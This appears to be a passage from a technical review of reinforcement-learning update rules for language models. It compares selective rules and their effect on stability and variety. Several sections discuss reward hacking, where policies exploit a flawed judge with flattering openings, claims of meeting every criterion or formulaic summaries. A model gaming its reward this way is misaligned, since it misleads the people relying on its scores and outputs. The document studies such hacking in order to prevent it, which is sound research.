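The experiments of Zhu and colleagues, also with checked maths answers, favour the opposite rule. This table shows the share of MATH test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with one attempt and with 256:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
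| Both, with positive rewards multiplied by 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The last column roughly measures variety, since a policy that always tries the same method gains little from extra attempts. Training only on failures kept entropy close to the starting model's, while training only on successes made it drop quickly.

The method in the last row is nearly the reverse of SoLS, because it gives successes less weight and keeps failures at full weight. It had the best single-attempt score in the table and lost almost none of the variety. Zhu and colleagues recommend it over training on failures alone, which made performance decline after hundreds of steps.

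The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. Negative samples from problems the model never solved hurt Reinforce in one, but training only on negative samples worked well in the other. The starting model may explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which are already strong at maths, so the probability taken from a wrong answer could shift to good alternatives. With Llama, Reinforce did worse than either method that trained only on successes.

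Training on failures is attractive for prose because it never directly reinforces an overrated response. But if "failure" means scoring below the average, good responses eventually count as failures, as the eight-response example shows. Zhu and colleagues avoided this because a correct answer always earned +1, regardless of the other responses in the batch. They leave open how their methods would behave with subjective or continuous rewards.

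### Updating only the uncertain tokens

A rule can also select which tokens within a text contribute to the update. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, kept the gradient from only the 20% of tokens where the policy's entropy was highest. They built on DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and used a program to check the maths answers.

Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are nearly certain. In over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. With only two possible tokens, entropy exceeds 0.672 only if the likelier one has a probability below about 60%. The uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the argument could go several ways. The most certain tokens usually completed a word or phrase.

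With an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the uncertain fifth did as well as ordinary training. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the model scored 7.7 points higher than with ordinary training on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME. Training on the other four fifths did much worse than ordinary training.

This rule should also help stability in prose. Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to updates that pushed down very likely tokens, and an entropy filter removes most of those updates. The filter would also keep training from directly penalising correct grammar in a response that the judge disliked for other reasons, although changes to the shared weights could still affect the grammar.

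The filter seems much less useful against reward hacking. Choices such as whether to open with flattery, or to end with a claim that the answer meets every criterion, typically fall on uncertain tokens. The filter would pass those updates and might concentrate training on them. Wang and colleagues did not test judged text, so both predictions are inferences.

### Masking failures that have drifted

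The nearest thing to a selective rule in use on judged text is DeepSeek's. The training described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops the policy gradient of a whole response if

$$A<0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}>\delta$$

The average is positive when the response has become less likely since the policy wrote it, so the mask removes failed responses whose probability training has already lowered far enough. If a failed response has become more likely, the average is negative and the mask allows the update, which lowers the response's probability again. SoLS would block that correction. DeepSeek takes π_old from the sampling software, so the mask also reacts to the training-inference mismatch.

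DeepSeek's researchers give a reason for the mask much like that of Papoudakis and colleagues. They say a model learns most from its own mistakes, but failures from a policy too different from the current one can mislead the model or destabilise training. In their experience, the mask stabilised some otherwise unstable runs.

But the rest of the objective restricts updates on successful responses much more than SoLS does. PPO's clipping still applies to every token. The mask doesn't apply to the KL penalty against the reference, so a response contributes to the penalty even when its policy gradient is dropped. The researchers found that different domains need different penalty strengths, and that maths can do better with a weak penalty or none.

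Rules provided the reward for some tasks, and a model acted as the judge for others. The recipe therefore shows that a large run that includes judged text can use a limit on failures. The report does not compare judged tasks with and without the mask, so it does not show what the mask contributes there.

### Skipping responses that are already likely

When each batch is used for only one update, PPO's clipping has almost no effect. Likelihood gating offers the best evidence on which updates destabilise training in that setting. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) skip any response whose average log-probability per token is above −0.15, or a typical token probability of 0.86.

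Their reason is a small theorem. If an update changes one token's probability from p to p + δ, the KL divergence is at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

Lowering a token's probability by 0.005 therefore increases KL about 25 times as much when the token starts at 0.99 as when it starts at 0.5. A small change in probability moves the policy furthest on responses made up of nearly certain tokens.

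They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on maths and on Countdown, both with checked answers. With one update per batch on Countdown, GRPO improved and then collapsed, while the gated version stayed stable. Several variations narrow down the cause:

| Variation on Countdown | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Skip likely responses of either sign | Stable |
| Skip the same share of responses at random | Collapsed within 100 steps |
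| Skip likely responses only if their advantage is positive | Collapsed |
| No gate, KL penalty with β = 0.001 | Collapsed at around step 900 |

In the third row, the gate removed positive updates on likely responses, but the negative updates on likely responses were still enough to cause a collapse. This supports the part of the argument about stability. Zhang and colleagues do not report the reverse test, a gate only on failures, so the result does not show that the positive updates were harmless. The gate acted mostly on failures. Of the tokens it skipped, 45 percent had a negative advantage and 6 percent had a positive one. The rest had an advantage of zero and would not have changed the policy.

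A KL penalty as weak as the one in the last row limits average drift but does little to prevent a single destructive update. A stronger penalty stabilised a related method that had neither ratios nor clipping. The researchers tried only one coefficient with GRPO, so a higher value might have worked there too.

If the policy has settled on a stock response that the judge overrates, the gate could keep that response in place even after the team fixes the judge. The response now gets negative advantages, but its tokens are very likely under the policy, so the gate skips the updates that would remove it. After changing the reward, a team that uses likelihood gating should probably switch it off or restart from an earlier checkpoint.

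### Tempering the highest scores

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, study a way to limit successes without clipping them. Their objective raises the log-probability of a response in proportion to its advantage, minus a penalty on the squared change since sampling:

$$A\ln\pi(y)-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\Big)^2$$

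Averaged over samples from the old policy, this leads to a target policy whose ratio to the old one, ρ, satisfies

$$\ln\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

The constant τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If τ is zero, ρ is e^(A/β), the same exponential form as the optimum under a KL penalty. If τ is positive, large advantages have far less effect:

| A/β | ρ if τ = 0 | ρ if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
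| 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |

The researchers call this pessimism because the policy does not depend entirely on a few very high scores. Adding β to each group-centred advantage guarantees that τ is at least 1. Unlike an ordinary baseline, this shift changes the target.

The eight-response example shows how much this could matter when the judge is flawed. With a β of 0.2, the exponential target gives the overrated response a probability of 98 percent. The pessimistic target gives it 33 percent and each good response 22 percent.

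Sakhi and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on maths problems with checkable answers, using samples 32 to 256 updates old. It stayed stable for β from 0.1 down to 0.001, while a method with a more aggressive target became unstable at the small values. They meant the method to protect the policy from the effects of having too few samples, not from a bad judge, so using it against reward hacking is an extrapolation. The target is also relative to the policy that generated the samples. If that policy keeps being updated, repeated training can still raise the probability of an overrated response for as long as the judge rewards it.

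### A version for judged text

Four changes would make a selective rule safer on free text. The evidence for them varies a good deal:

| Change | What it should prevent | Closest evidence | Reward in that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty against the reference on every sample | Gradual takeover by overrated responses | Comparisons with and without a penalty, and DeepSeek's recipe | Judged, or mixed |
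| Limit on positive updates | Fast takeover, loss of variety | RAFT without clipping, tempered targets | Verifiable |
| Mask that measures probability moved | Numerical collapse | DPPO | Mostly verifiable, with some runs on a reward model |
| Judge that changes during training | Repeated use of the same error | Varying rubrics, adversarially trained reward models | Judged |

The first three fit into one update. With M as DPPO's mask, which covers both signs and leaves corrective updates alone, the gradient for a token is

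$$\rho_t\Big[M_tA_t-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$$

#### Keeping the penalty outside the mask

The formula keeps the penalty outside the mask so that the penalty always acts. If the trainer put it in the reward instead, it would become part of the advantage and could change the advantage's sign. Suppose a response has an advantage of +0.5 and has drifted 20 nats from the reference, with a β of 0.05. The penalty is 1.0, so the combined advantage is −0.5 and SoLS would treat the response as a failure. If the response had become more than 20 percent more likely since sampling, SoLS would then block the update that pulls it back.

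The token-level penalty omits each token's effect on later drift, which is the weakness described earlier. A team could keep the whole-response version by computing the penalty as a second advantage and applying no mask to it.

The conflicting studies of KL penalties showed that the penalty's effect depends on β and on the judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the common position that a token-level penalty greatly reduces reward hacking but restricts what the policy can learn, and it proposes a penalty on the distribution of responses instead. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments remain the best reason to include some restraint when a model grades the text.

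#### Limiting successes

PPO's clipping, DPPO's mask and the pessimistic target would all slow the spread of an overrated response. This gives the team more time to notice it but doesn't change the policy that training ends with. Multiplying positive advantages by 0.1, as Zhu and colleagues did with rewards, is simpler to try. It needs more care when a judge scores the responses, because negative updates then dominate, and they can make good responses less likely if those happen to score below average.

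Some methods limit updates only on successes that look suspicious. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) computes the smallest change to the reward model's weights that would flip the sign of a response's advantage, and reweights responses by this margin. It reports less hacking and a higher true reward. This is the closest match to SoLS under a learned reward because it also relies on the sign of the advantage, but it gives less weight to signs that a small change could flip instead of treating every positive sign as reliable. It could still reinforce an overrated response whose advantage is large and robust to such changes.

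*IR³* (2026) filters successes more directly. It splits the estimated reward into a clean part and a hacking part. In one of its four repair strategies, the model learns from a response only if the hacking part is below a threshold. This filter can only catch hacks already identified in the estimate.

#### Changing the judge

None of these limits corrects the judge's errors. The most direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the judge on them, so that its training data includes the kind of text it currently overrates. The evidence for changing the reward during judged training is encouraging, but it comes from cheaper substitutes for this remedy.

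*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step. All responses to a prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation earns nothing for the summary when that criterion is removed. The method can't help if the full rubric omits something important, which was the main problem in the medical studies.

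*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trains reward models on text designed to fool them. Policies trained against these models drifted less from the reference per token, and an LLM judge preferred their responses. The most heavily trained reward model had a worse loss on held-out data than the ordinary one but produced better policies. This agrees with the earlier finding that a judge's accuracy on existing text poorly predicts how it will hold up in training.

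#### The missing experiment

A team could test this directly, without a large model, by training the same policy against the same judge with PPO's one-sided clipping, with SoLS, and with SoLS plus a KL penalty on every sample. A fourth run could keep SoLS's rule for failures and restore clipping for successes. All four runs should reuse each batch several times, because the rules barely differ on fresh samples.

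The team would then compare gold scores at equal KL from the reference and count repeated phrases across unrelated prompts. If the inference is right, plain SoLS should raise the judge's score fastest and reach its peak gold score earliest. If its gold score falls no more than that of the run with the penalty, unlimited positive updates are less dangerous than the arithmetic suggests.
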